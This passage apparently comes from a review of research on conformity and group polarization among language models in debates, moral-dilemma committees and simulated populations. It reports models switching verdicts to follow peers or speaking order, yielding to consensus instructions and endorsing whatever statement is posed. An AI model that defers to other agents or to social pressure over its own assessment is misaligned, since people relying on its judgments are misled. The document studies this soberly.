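|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agreement, friendly tone | 92.3 | 81.0 | 70.7 |
| Strong agreement, neutral | 87.3 | 69.7 | 66.7 |
| Strong agreement, hostile tone | 16.7 | 19.3 | 9.7 |
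| Leaning towards disagreement, hostile tone | 12.0 | 23.0 | 43.7 |
| Member's last option same as its first | 94.6 | 92.2 | 94.5 |

Changing the tone therefore made friendly committees quarrelsome but barely changed their answers. Across all committees of two and three, the final option matched the initial one in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. A separate model that read the hostile replies without seeing the labels or the tone gave the same rating in 82% to 92% of cases, so the replies weren't just mislabelled. Even hostile members rarely rejected a message outright. Only nine of 7,797 replies expressed strong disagreement.

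Members often changed their answers when they conceded. When a peer had leaned towards disagreement and a member then strongly agreed with that peer, the member switched options every time in the same-model and same-family committees and 55% of the time in the mixed ones. Each figure is based on only 16 to 20 turns. In one such case, the peer had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the member had not considered. Members who kept disagreeing switched at most 3.1% of the time.

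Qian also checked whether the members were too polite to challenge each other. In 300 cases from the mixed committees, one member was privately instructed to oppose the message it was answering. The member it opposed then leaned towards disagreement in 76% of its replies, compared with 26% in the original debates, but changed its option only 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4%.

One reason for this stability may be that each member can see its own earlier answer. The average probability of the option Qwen3.8-27B chose rose from 46% before it had stated an answer to 93% at its first debate turn, when that answer was in the prompt. For Inkling, it rose from 78% to 99%. Qian attributes these jumps to stating an answer. After that, a peer's objection barely changed the probability. The models seem more likely to be staying consistent with their written answers than weighing objections and rejecting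 them, although the probabilities are consistent with both.

The members could also have started too close together to shift much. Even without a tone instruction, 65% to 92% of replies expressed strong agreement, so many pairs probably began with compatible answers and had little reason to change them.

The study measures whether positions change, not whether they become more extreme. A move from "mostly disagree" to either "completely disagree" or "mostly agree" counts as a change. Some questions, such as one that offers a choice among religions, have no more extreme option. At most 7.8% of comparisons in any setting showed a different option, so shifts toward an extreme that were large enough to change the chosen option must have been rare. The study could not detect smaller shifts, or any shift by a member that started at the end of its scale.

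For a finer measurement, Qian had the two open models rate their own earlier position text from 1 to 7, once after a peer's argument and once after meaningless filler of similar length. When both sides had leaned towards disagreement, Qwen's rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument, so opposition made it a little less committed. Inkling's fell only from 6.97 to 6.84. After a peer's strong agreement, Qwen's two ratings were almost identical, at 6.84 and 6.86. Group polarization would raise the rating in that case, but 6.84 out of 7 leaves almost no room for a rise.

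### Neutral members who had to choose a side

*An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Min Choi et al., 2025) reported much more movement. Its roughly 2,600 debates covered basic income, immigration, the death penalty, elite education and equal pay. Prompts assigned some agents to argue for a proposal and others against it. Another agent, always GPT-4o, was told to stay neutral. After each of three rounds, it picked the side it found more persuasive.

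The researchers varied the number of debaters on each side and the size of the model they ran on, using models such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo. They treated size as a stand-in for ability.

| Debaters for the proposal | Debaters against it | Rounds in which the neutral member chose "for" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 large | 1 large | 64% |
| 1 large | 2 large | 39% |
| 1 large | 1 small | 74% |
| 1 small | 1 large | 40% |
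| 2 large | 1 small | 83% |
| 2 small | 1 large | 42% |

The neutral member tended to side with the larger group, and even more with the more capable model. It usually sided with one large model over two small ones. When two large models argued against a small one, in 64% of debates the neutral member backed the large models in all three rounds.

Choi and colleagues call this conformity, but there are at least two other explanations. First, the larger side presented more arguments, since every debater could speak three times a round. Second, the neutral member had to choose somebody, so it couldn't remain neutral even if neither side persuaded it. Its choice is closer to a judgment about who argued better than to an opinion about basic income, since someone can think the case for a policy is better argued and still oppose the policy.

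The comparison controls for the model's own leanings because each arrangement is paired with one in which the sides are swapped. Those leanings were visible on the death penalty, where GPT-4o favoured the opponents more than it did on other topics.

Choi and colleagues also say that debates grew more extreme, but they didn't measure this on a scale. Their evidence is an example in which eight debaters argue against one about whether to reduce elite education. An early speaker in the majority wants to balance elite and public schools, later ones complain about unfair resources, and the last calls for abolishing elite education. The statements escalate, but they come from four different debaters, all instructed to defend the same side, so they don't show any one debater adopting a stronger view.

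### Party loyalists with and without an audience

In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had language models debate gun control, abortion, immigration and climate. Prompts gave each debater the identity of a Republican, a Democrat or an American with no stated party, including a short life story and trusted news sources. Each debate had ten rounds, plus opening and closing statements, and the researchers ran each one ten times. Another model, Mistral 7B, read each statement and scored the speaker's agreement with a proposal from 1 to 7.

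In debates between one Republican, one Democrat and one neutral agent, the Republican tended to drift towards the other two, while the others mostly kept their positions. This happened with several models, which suggests that the Republican role was harder for them to sustain.

Like-minded groups matter more for the question of group polarization. Bandaru and colleagues first paired Llama 3.2 agents playing two Republicans or two Democrats, and found little sign that either party's views hardened. One of the two Republicans often abandoned its role and argued the other way. Bandaru and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues, which used older models that rated their own attitudes, also found no hardening among members of the same party.

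Then they added a neutral member, and the partisans became more extreme in three of the eight combinations of party and topic. Two Republicans did so on immigration, and two Democrats did so on gun control and abortion. On gun control, the neutral member followed the Democrats. The strongest case came from a variant in which the members knew each other's gender. Two female Democrats and a female neutral debated immigration, and all three moved away from the midpoint and finished close together.

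These results fit the definition of group polarization better than anything in the debates with a GPT-4o judge. Oddly, adding a moderate listener hardened a group's views even though like-minded company alone did not. The instructions may explain this, because they told party members to influence the neutral one, which gave a Republican with a neutral listener a reason to argue harder. Mistral scored what the members wrote, so stronger advocacy would look the same as a stronger opinion.

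Factors unrelated to persuasion also changed the scores. The order of speakers changed the average scores significantly on three of the four topics, and announcing that the debate was about to end moved Republicans towards the Democratic position on most topics. The researchers also counted a group as an echo chamber if the trend lines of its average scores moved away from 4, so even a gentle slope could qualify.

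### An echo chamber with a hundred members

*Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024) reports the most dramatic result. A hundred copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, in the versions OpenAI released in June 2023, discussed whether AI should have human rights, or whether a student with a master's degree should go on to a doctorate or find a job. The prompt gave each copy one of five stances, from −2 to +2, and a short reason for it, with twenty copies starting at each stance. In each of ten rounds, every copy read the opinions of five others and chose a stance again.

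Ohagi controlled who read whom. For a copy with a positive stance s, the chance of reading a peer with stance r depended on

1 / (1 + e^(−α(r − s)))

and the rule for negative stances is its mirror image. A higher α means a stronger echo chamber. At α = 1, a copy at +1 was about six times as likely to read a given peer at +2 as one at −1. At α = 0.5, it was only about 2.3 times as likely. The rule does more than pair like with like, because it favours peers who are on the same side and further out.

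Here is where the hundred copies ended on AI rights, in English:

| | Weaker echo chamber (α = 0.5) | Stronger echo chamber (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | All chose "better not to give" | 69 "better not to give", 31 "better to give" |
| GPT-4 | 99 "must not give", 1 "better not to give" | 55 "must not give", 45 "must give" |

In the stronger echo chamber, copies of GPT-4 split into two camps. Their average opinion barely moved, so this isn't group polarization. On the doctorate question, they also split into two extreme camps, even in the weaker echo chamber. But when the discussion was in Japanese, every copy of both models ended up neutral on that question.

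The weaker echo chamber led to near-unanimity on AI rights, and the GPT-4 copies converged at the end of the scale. The echo chamber can't be the main cause, since Ohagi found no significant difference when α was zero and copies read peers at random. He suggests that each model tends toward a particular stance, which emerges in discussion.

The starting distribution also mattered. When Ohagi had 60 of the copies start at "better to give" and 10 at each other stance, the group's average stance began half a point in favour of rights. At α = 0.5, the GPT-4 copies then all ended at "must give", the opposite extreme from before. This is a large case of group polarization by the usual definition, though ten copies held that extreme stance from the beginning, so none had to move beyond the initial range.

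Ohagi also estimated how the GPT-4 copies updated. On average, a copy's new stance was about 0.72 times its old one plus 0.53 times the average stance it had read. These weights add up to 1.25, whereas in DeGroot's rule they add up to 1. A copy at +1 whose peers also averaged +1 should therefore move to +1.25, which would be real amplification. But copies that stay at the end of the scale while reading milder peers would produce the same weights, since for a copy at +2 whose peers average +1, the formula predicts +1.97, almost no change.

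When every prompt described a stubborn person who always thinks he is right, the copies' opinions after ten rounds were almost the same as at the start.

### Why the results differ

The five studies started from different kinds of opinion and measured different things.

| Study | Source of the starting views | Make-up of the group | What counted as the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* | Assigned ratings | Three in favour, one neutral | Own rating, −3 to +3 |
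| Qian | The models' own answers | Two or three, often in agreement | Own choice of survey option |
| Choi and colleagues | Assigned sides, plus a neutral member | Opposed sides | Side that the neutral member found more persuasive |
| Bandaru and colleagues | Assigned party identities | Opposed parties, or two of one party with or without a neutral | Another model's score of each statement, 1 to 7 |
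| Ohagi | Assigned stances and reasons | All stances equally common, with skewed contact | Own choice among five stances |

**Assigned or native opinions.** When a prompt assigns an opinion, the model may later drift back towards its own. The models playing Republicans who moved left and the hundred copies that agreed on AI rights could be examples, like the anchors in the diagnosis experiments. The members of Qian's committees had no assigned roles, and they mostly kept their positions. This explanation doesn't cover every result. The copies with assigned ratings of 0 to +3 hardly moved on average, perhaps because the models' own views were near the middle or because compromise was the quickest way to agree.

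A role can also keep a debater from changing its position. Experiments that instruct debaters to defend one side, or to be stubborn, can't show how readily the model would change position without those instructions.

**Like-minded or mixed groups.** The copies rated 0 to +3 mostly leaned the same way at the start, as human groups that polarize do, but neither they nor most of the same-party groups polarized. Ohagi's population did polarize when 60% began mildly in favour of AI rights. So a shared lean isn't enough to make language models polarize, though it can determine which extreme they reach when they do.

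Ohagi's scale has only two steps on each side, so one step moves a copy from a mild view to the most extreme one. Survey options can be just as coarse. The finer scales have other problems, because Mistral's scores can reflect rhetoric, and a group that already includes a +3 has limited room to rise. None of the studies measured opinions that the models held without instruction on a fine scale with room at both ends.

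We can't yet tell whether newer models are steadier, because the studies that found large shifts used older models and no researcher here reran an old design on newer ones. In Ohagi's experiment, the more capable model went to extremes, while GPT-3.5 mostly settled on milder stances on AI rights.

None of the five studies included a full control in which models answered the same questions again without a discussion. Qian's filler comparison comes closest, but it covers only how strongly two models endorsed their earlier text. Some of the movement over ten rounds, whether a Republican agent becoming more moderate or a copy of GPT-4 becoming more extreme, might have happened without other participants.

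## Experiments on moral judgments

Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, but in many of them two moral theories favour different choices, so researchers can describe a group's shift as a move toward one theory or the other. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you pull a lever that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Utilitarians judge an act by its total consequences, so they favour saving the five in both cases. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than the alternative, and many would refuse to push the man. Psychologists call the footbridge case a personal dilemma because the harm is direct and physical, and they call the trolley case an impersonal one.

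### The utilitarian shift in human groups

*Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2021) found that people's judgments of such dilemmas were more utilitarian when they agreed on them in a group than when they judged alone. The discussion did not change what members thought individually, according to the paper's highlights, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2021) reprinted, so members had agreed to verdicts they did not necessarily hold. The French students who discussed de Gaulle in 1969, by contrast, kept their more extreme ratings afterwards. Groups were also less stressed than individuals after the dilemmas, which suggests that sharing a decision to harm someone makes it easier to bear.

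Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, tested whether the shift occurs because groups give more weight to consequences, give less weight to moral norms, or are less reluctant to act. Only the weight given to consequences made a difference. The two studies are compatible, since calmer people may find it easier to think about consequences. But if shared responsibility simply made people bolder, you would expect groups to be less reluctant to act, and Rokosz and colleagues did not find this.

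Human groups don't always move towards the greatest total benefit. In a 2021 study by Ayumi Ueshima, Hugo Mercier and Tatsuya Kameda, discussing how to divide limited resources led people to focus on whoever would be worst off.

### Six models, alone and in groups

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same shift in six models from 2024 and 2025. In the solo condition, one copy read a dilemma, wrote an argument, and rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and gave a rating in each round. Each copy then wrote a final argument and rating, which the prompt described as private.

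Groups gave higher ratings than single copies, by 0.31 on the logit (log-odds) scale. The shift came from the personal dilemmas, where it was 0.59. Ratings of impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly. Pairs and groups of three did not differ reliably.

A shift of 0.59 multiplies the odds of a rating at or above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. Suppose a single copy rates an act 5 or higher 20% of the time, or odds of 1 to 4. In a group, the odds become 1.8 to 4, or about 31%. The table applies the same calculation to each model's shift, starting from 20%.

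| Model | Shift | Ratings of 5 or higher in a group, if 20% alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.65 | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.23 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 36% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.68 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 (groups of three only) | 31% |

For GPT-4.1, the shift was not statistically significant in pairs. The analysis also treats ratings by copies in the same conversation as independent, which probably makes all these results look more certain than they are. But the shift in personal dilemmas is nearly twelve times its standard error, so it would probably still be significant after a correction.

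Other dilemmas gave mixed results. On a set based on historical events, groups were again more utilitarian. On a third set, which compared harmful action with harmful inaction, Qwen2.5 groups became less accepting of harmful action, while groups of GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 became less accepting of harmful inaction.

The shift on personal dilemmas also differs from group polarization in the usual sense, because it went against the models' initial lean. When the models rated these dilemmas alone, their averages ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, all below the neutral point of 4. Group polarization would have pushed the ratings further down, towards "completely unacceptable", but they rose. Because the ratings started below neutral, a higher rating often means that a group found the act less unacceptable, not that it endorsed the act.

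### One dilemma, round by round

Keshmirian and colleagues print one discussion in full. In an occupied territory, an enemy doctor plans to perform a fatal experiment on one of a parent's two children. He lets the parent choose which child to bring him, and if the parent refuses, he will take both. Two copies of a model rated the decision to choose:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Private rating |
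|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Second copy | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first copy's opening answer of 2 is the closest to independent, since the second copy had read it before answering 3. Both copies finished far above their opening answers, so they did more than average their views.

The copies made their main arguments early. In its first message, the first copy pointed out that choosing might save one child and that the parent was acting under duress. The second copy agreed and added in round 2 that the choice could show "moral resilience". After that, the copies mostly praised and repeated each other's points. In round 4, the second copy raised its rating to 6 partly because 5 "might still underestimate the complexity of the situation", although complexity is no reason to find an act more acceptable. Its messages in rounds 5 and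 6 are nearly identical.

Much of this reasoning isn't utilitarian either. A coerced parent may deserve less blame even if the choice was wrong, so sympathetic reasoning about the parent can raise a copy's rating without giving more weight to consequences. Ratings of how acceptable a decision was combine a judgment of the act with a judgment of the person. Sympathy may explain part of the rise, though it can't easily explain why ratings rose only for personal dilemmas.

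Keshmirian and colleagues also ran the arguments through programs that classify emotions. One program labelled 39% of solo arguments and 19% of group arguments as disgust. Another labelled 12% of solo arguments and 33% of group arguments as approval. The researchers connect this change in tone with the utilitarian shift, but an argument that opens with "I appreciate your thoughtful analysis" may be labelled as approval whatever its position on the act.

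### Three possible causes

In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, all three causes make a group more willing to act, so the dilemma can't show which one is responsible. The CNI questionnaire, named after consequences, norms and inaction, adds situations in which their effects should differ. The table shows how each cause should change a group's willingness to act.

| Situation | More weight on consequences | Less weight on norms | Less reluctance to act |
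|---|---|---|---|
| Acting does more good, and a norm calls for it | Up | Down | Up |
| Acting does more good, but a norm forbids it | Up | Up | Up |
| Not acting does more good, and a norm forbids acting | Down | Up | Up |
| Not acting does more good, but a norm calls for acting | Down | Down | Up |

With all six models combined, groups changed significantly only in the first situation, where they became more willing to act. Keshmirian and colleagues interpret this as groups giving more weight to consequences, as human groups do. But that should also have raised ratings in the second situation, where acting does more good but breaks a norm. The personal dilemmas have this same structure, so the questionnaire did not reproduce the shift it was meant to explain.

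The results for individual models are harder to interpret. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a norm when the benefit was large, and that Llama 3.3 groups showed the largest utilitarian shift. They describe these as the same kind of change, but GPT-4.1's coefficient is positive (0.43) and Llama's is negative (−0.87). They also write that Llama groups grew more favourable to decisions with the worst outcomes, but their example is the situation in which acting does the most good.

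A second questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, separates two attitudes. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone, including strangers. Instrumental harm is a willingness to harm someone for the greater good. Here too, the numbers and the text disagree. Keshmirian and colleagues write that impartial beneficence increased significantly in groups. In the first version of their paper, from July 2025, the table shows a decrease for five of the six models:

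| Model | Impartial beneficence, group compared with solo | Instrumental harm, group compared with solo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −0.27 | +3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.15 | +1.67 |
| Llama 3.3 | −5.36 | +1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.23 | +1.43 |
| Qwen3 | +0.12 | −0.43 |
| QwQ | −0.77 | +2.61 |

If the signs are right, most groups became more tolerant of harm as a means and, if anything, less impartial. That would undercut the paper's claim that greater impartiality explains the shift in some models. The signs in the first column may be reversed, since a later conference poster by Keshmirian and colleagues describes GPT-4.1 groups as more concerned with beneficence. Reversing both columns would make most groups less tolerant of harm, which contradicts the main result.

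The evidence for a shift on personal dilemmas is much stronger than the evidence for any proposed cause. Five of the six models showed greater acceptance of instrumental harm, which is the clearest clue to the cause, but this is nearly the same finding as the shift itself.

### Whether discussion causes the shift

The main comparison doesn't control for the effect of answering repeatedly. Solo copies answered once, while copies in a group wrote six replies before their final one. The group prompt also gave consensus as the goal.

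The extra attempts alone may explain part of the shift. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) found that OpenAI's reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, tended to give more utilitarian answers to the footbridge dilemma than its other models, although they often refused to answer. On the trolley dilemma, all four models he tested gave utilitarian answers once he reworded the question. Similarly, groups differed from single copies only in personal dilemmas. Perhaps six rounds of writing have an effect similar to one long stretch of reasoning. The solo ratings partly support this. QwQ, a reasoning model, was the most utilitarian of the six, but Qwen3, also a reasoning model, was no more utilitarian than Llama 3.3 or Qwen2.5.

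Himmelreich's study also shows how much the wording of a prompt matters. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o had seemed opposed to pulling the lever, but only because the question "Should I...?" triggered safety refusals. When Himmelreich asked whether pulling it was permissible, the model gave the utilitarian answer. The solo and group prompts in Keshmirian and colleagues' experiment differ more than these two questions do.

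In the poster, Keshmirian and colleagues describe a control that could settle part of this, in which a single model repeatedly criticizes and revises its own reasoning. The poster gives no result for it. It does report what happened when they changed the members of the group:

| Group | Compared with | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Solo | +0.29 |
| Different models | Solo | −0.30 |
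| Models of different sizes | Solo | +1.40 |
| Both told to reason deontologically | First round | +0.38 |
| One told to reason deontologically, one as a utilitarian | First round | −0.32 |

Pairs of different models became less utilitarian. If they had the same six rounds and the same instruction to agree, then neither the rounds nor the instruction is enough to make every group more utilitarian, and the choice of partner matters too. Keshmirian and colleagues recommend mixing moral outlooks to undo the utilitarian shift. Diversity alone doesn't seem to undo it, though, because pairing models of different sizes produced the largest increase in utilitarian judgments.

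Two copies prompted as deontologists also moved towards utilitarianism, the opposite of what group polarization predicts for a group that starts out in agreement. The prompt's effect may wear off, so that the copies return to the model's usual view, much as some models in the political debates drifted out of the Republican role.

Such effects would be easier to separate if experimenters fixed what each peer argues. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), one model judges a dilemma and then hears from three peers, using prompts that assign a peer its position on a seven-point scale.

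### Everyday disputes

People ask chatbots whether they were wrong in a family argument more often than whether to push a man off a bridge. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 1,000 such everyday disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", selected for the most disagreement among commenters. The debaters were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, models from early 2025 that newer releases have since replaced. They could blame the poster, the other party, both or nobody, or ask for more information.

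In the first format, two models gave their verdicts simultaneously. If they disagreed, each read the other's answer and replied again, for up to four rounds. The prompt instructed models to make the correct verdict their first priority and not to switch just to reach consensus.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
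| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

(The outcomes for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, so at least one of those figures must be slightly wrong.)

GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini. It was also the most lenient towards posters, blaming only the other party in 79% to 85% of its first verdicts, compared with about 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini, so most changes of verdict were towards clearing the poster. In debates with GPT-4.1 that began in disagreement, Gemini switched from blaming the poster to blaming only the other party about a third of the time, and Claude switched from blaming both sides to blaming only the other party about a quarter of the time. The final verdicts were similar to GPT-4.1's first ones.

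When Claude debated Gemini, Claude's most common switch was instead from clearing the poster to blaming both sides, while Gemini's was from blaming the poster alone to blaming both. On the same set of disputes, Claude therefore became harsher toward posters when debating Gemini and more lenient when debating its other partner.

The models' stated reasons changed along with their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identify up to five values that each explanation appealed to, such as personal autonomy or empathy. In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap between the two models' values grew by 30% to 60%, and Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal boundaries. The models may have been persuaded by their opponents' reasons, or they may have switched verdicts for some other reason and then used those reasons to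 defend the new verdict.

The study also has a solo baseline, which shows how much a model's answers can change before any discussion. Alone, Gemini blamed only the other party in about 27% of disputes and both sides in about 24%. In the first round of a debate, before it had read any other answers, the figures were about 51% and 7%. Its first-round verdict matched its solo verdict only 54% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Claude changed much less. Gemini evidently responded to the debate prompt, which differed from the solo prompt in several ways, including the model's assigned role and the length of explanation allowed. Comparing Gemini's solo answers with its final verdicts would therefore attribute changes caused by the prompt to discussion. Keshmirian and colleagues' main comparison, between solo and group ratings, has the same weakness.

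### The order of speaking

In the second format, the models spoke in turn, so later speakers could read earlier verdicts before giving their own. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, but only 40% of the time in the reverse order. Gemini also usually followed whichever model spoke before it.

GPT-4.1 therefore looked like the most stubborn model in simultaneous debates but deferred readily when it spoke second. To separate the two tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model in which each verdict gets a score:

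score = the model's usual preference + how well the verdict suits the dispute + inertia + conformity

Inertia applies if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round. Conformity grows with the number of times the verdict has already appeared, and the researchers estimated it separately for earlier rounds and for the current one. Each number below is the factor by which an effect multiplies the odds of a verdict.

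| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this verdict last round | 8.3 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Each time it appeared in earlier rounds | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Each time it has appeared in this round | 9.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 |

Suppose a model would normally choose a verdict 20% of the time. If one peer has just given that verdict in the same round, the probability rises to about 70% for GPT-4.1 and 57% for Gemini, but stays at about 20% for Claude. Allowing for differences between individual debates reduced the multiplier on GPT-4.1's odds from about 9 to about 6, but barely changed how the models compared with each other.

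GPT-4.1 seems to follow others until it has stated a verdict, and then to stick with that verdict. This resembles Qian's finding that models became far more certain of a survey answer once their own earlier choice was in the prompt. In the simultaneous format, every model states a verdict before it can read the others' answers.

When three models spoke in turn, they reached consensus on nearly every dispute, but the verdict could depend on the speaking order. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, over 70% of the verdicts blamed only the other party. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

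One of these debates was about a man who refused to spend his savings on a trip to Disneyland, which his girlfriend had called a dealbreaker. Gemini spoke first and blamed the girlfriend. Claude blamed nobody, and GPT-4.1 began its reply by agreeing with Claude. Gemini, now outnumbered, kept blaming the girlfriend for another round, then blamed both partners, and finally blamed nobody without giving a new argument. Blaming both partners took Gemini further from the others' view that neither had done wrong, even though it looks like a compromise.

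Not every model shows order effects. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from late 2025, rarely changed its verdict and was, if anything, slightly less likely to choose a verdict that another model had just given.

The researchers also changed the instructions for simultaneous debates. When they made consensus as important as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often, GPT-4.1 most of all. The share of GPT-4.1's debates with Gemini that ended without agreement fell from 17% to 7%. When the researchers instructed models to concentrate on convincing their opponent, that share rose to 24%. An instruction to seek consensus can therefore have a large effect, which is another reason to be careful with Keshmirian and colleagues' group results.

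### Why a shift shows neither error nor improvement

Keshmirian and colleagues' poster describes a dilemma in which a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect many people with a deadly disease and can't stop him legally. The doctor considers poisoning the patient in the personal version, and pressing a hospital override that will end the patient's life in the impersonal version. In a hypothetical case, a model alone rates the poisoning 2 and the override 4, while a group of its copies rates both 4.

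The group has corrected an inconsistency if the method of killing makes no moral difference, but it has stopped noticing something the single copy got right if poisoning a patient with your own hands is a worse betrayal of a doctor's duty. The ratings fit both interpretations. Calling the shift a bias, as Keshmirian and colleagues sometimes do, assumes that the solo answer was better. They are right that a hospital would want to know if its committee of models were readier than a single model to approve harming a patient. That is a reason to test the committee before relying on it, but it doesn't show which answer is correct.

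Comparing a group's verdicts across speaking orders and partners can expose an unreliable procedure, even without an answer key. If the same models clear a poster when GPT-4.1 speaks first and blame the poster when Claude does, the difference can't come from the facts of the dispute. At least one of those verdicts is wrong, or the dispute is so close that neither deserves much confidence. If pairs of identical models grow more utilitarian and mixed pairs less so on the same dilemmas, the two shifts can hardly both be improvements. But a group that gave the same verdict in every order and with every partner could still be wrong.

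## Simulated populations of models

Most experiments on debate use between two and ten models. Social scientists also build simulated populations of a hundred or more, usually to study how opinions spread among people. A typical simulation works like this:

1. The researchers give each copy of a language model a persona, such as a name, age, job and political leaning, and usually a starting opinion on a numbered scale. They call each copy an agent.
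2. A network determines who can talk to whom. In the simplest version, everyone can meet everyone.
3. At each step, a program picks two connected agents. One writes a message, and the other reads it and responds.
4. The program converts the response into a position on the scale. It may also add the exchange to the agents' memories, which are text that goes into their later prompts.
5. After many steps, the researchers compare the final opinions with the starting ones.

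Older simulations replaced conversation with formulas, such as the averaging rules. Language models can respond to the arguments themselves, but they have tendencies that people may not share. A simulation that imitates society poorly can therefore still be good evidence about language models.

### Drift towards the accepted view

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used ten copies of GPT-3.5 and 15 topics with an accepted answer, such as whether global warming is real. Chuang and colleagues wrote a true and a false statement about each topic. Two agents started at each of five positions, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and the group then had 100 exchanges.

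In some runs, the prompt also told agents to show confirmation bias. The weak version made them more likely to believe information that supported their beliefs. The strong version told them to dismiss all contrary information. The table gives averages over the 15 topics, and spread is the standard deviation. Every population began with an average of 0 and a spread of 1.49.

| Statement | Confirmation bias | Final average | Final spread |
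|---|---|---|---|
| False | None | −1.33 | 0.60 |
| False | Weak | −0.96 | 0.87 |
| False | Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 |
| True | None | +0.52 | 0.66 |
| True | Weak | +0.56 | 0.95 |
| True | Strong | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Without the extra instruction, agents moved towards the accepted view regardless of their personas. Chuang and colleagues considered this a limitation because they wanted to simulate people who resist the scientific consensus.

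Their study also has a re-answering control, which is rare in this field. Agents with the same personas and starting opinions each reported their opinion ten times without any contact, about as often as an agent in the main experiment responded to a message. These isolated agents also tended to move towards the accepted view. Much of the movement therefore didn't need discussion, as you would expect if the model has an anchor at the accepted view.

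Chuang and colleagues also started all ten agents at the same extreme on global warming, so averaging their opinions couldn't have moved the group. But when every agent strongly agreed that global warming was a hoax, the average fell from +2 to −1.3. When every agent strongly disagreed that global warming was real, the average rose from −2 to −1.2. Both groups began by denying global warming, but the first moved 3.3 points towards the accepted view and the second only 0.8, so the wording evidently mattered as well as the belief.

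The strong instruction kept opinions apart mostly by preventing them from changing. With the true statement, the spread ended at 1.52, almost exactly where it started, so the result isn't much evidence that discussion splits agents into opposing camps. Tests with GPT-4, the open model Vicuna-33B and populations of twenty agents showed similar trends.

### Agreement with opposite statements

*Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025) used the Ship of Theseus as its topic to avoid questions with a scientific answer. The ancient puzzle is whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has gradually replaced every part. The agents were 140 copies of Mistral-7B Instruct or Llama-3-8B, small open models from 2023 and 2024. Each agent held an opinion from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

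Some populations discussed the statement that the ship was still the same, and others discussed the statement that it was completely different. When opinions started out spread evenly across the scale, or split between its two ends, the population came to agree with whichever statement it discussed.

Those two results would contradict each other if they reflected views about ships, so they are better evidence of an agreement bias, a tendency to endorse the statement under discussion. A researcher who tried only one wording might have concluded that the models held a firm view about identity.

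Using both wordings gives a rough way to separate belief from agreement. Suppose a group's final distance from neutral under one wording is a + v, where a is its tendency to agree with any statement and v is its belief about the topic. The opposite wording then gives a − v, so the average of the two results is a, and half their difference is v.

Applying this calculation to Chuang and colleagues' results without confirmation bias gives a pull of about 0.93 towards the accepted view and an agreement tendency of about −0.41. Their agents were thus slightly inclined to reject statements, the opposite of the bias in the ship simulation. The calculation assumes the two effects add up, which may not be true. Chuang and colleagues suspect that training had taught the model to refute falsehoods more readily than to endorse truths. Their statements also began with "Theory XYZ claims that", which may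 have made the agents more doubtful. Agreement bias therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

In the ship simulation, the two models also reached agreement differently. Mistral agents readily accepted arguments from agents who endorsed the statement and resisted arguments from those who didn't. Llama agents accepted most arguments, but still favoured the side that endorsed the statement. When the population started out split between the extremes, Llama agents accepted opinions that agreed with the statement almost every time and opinions that disagreed with it between 28% and 98% of the time, depending on the opinions of the two agents.

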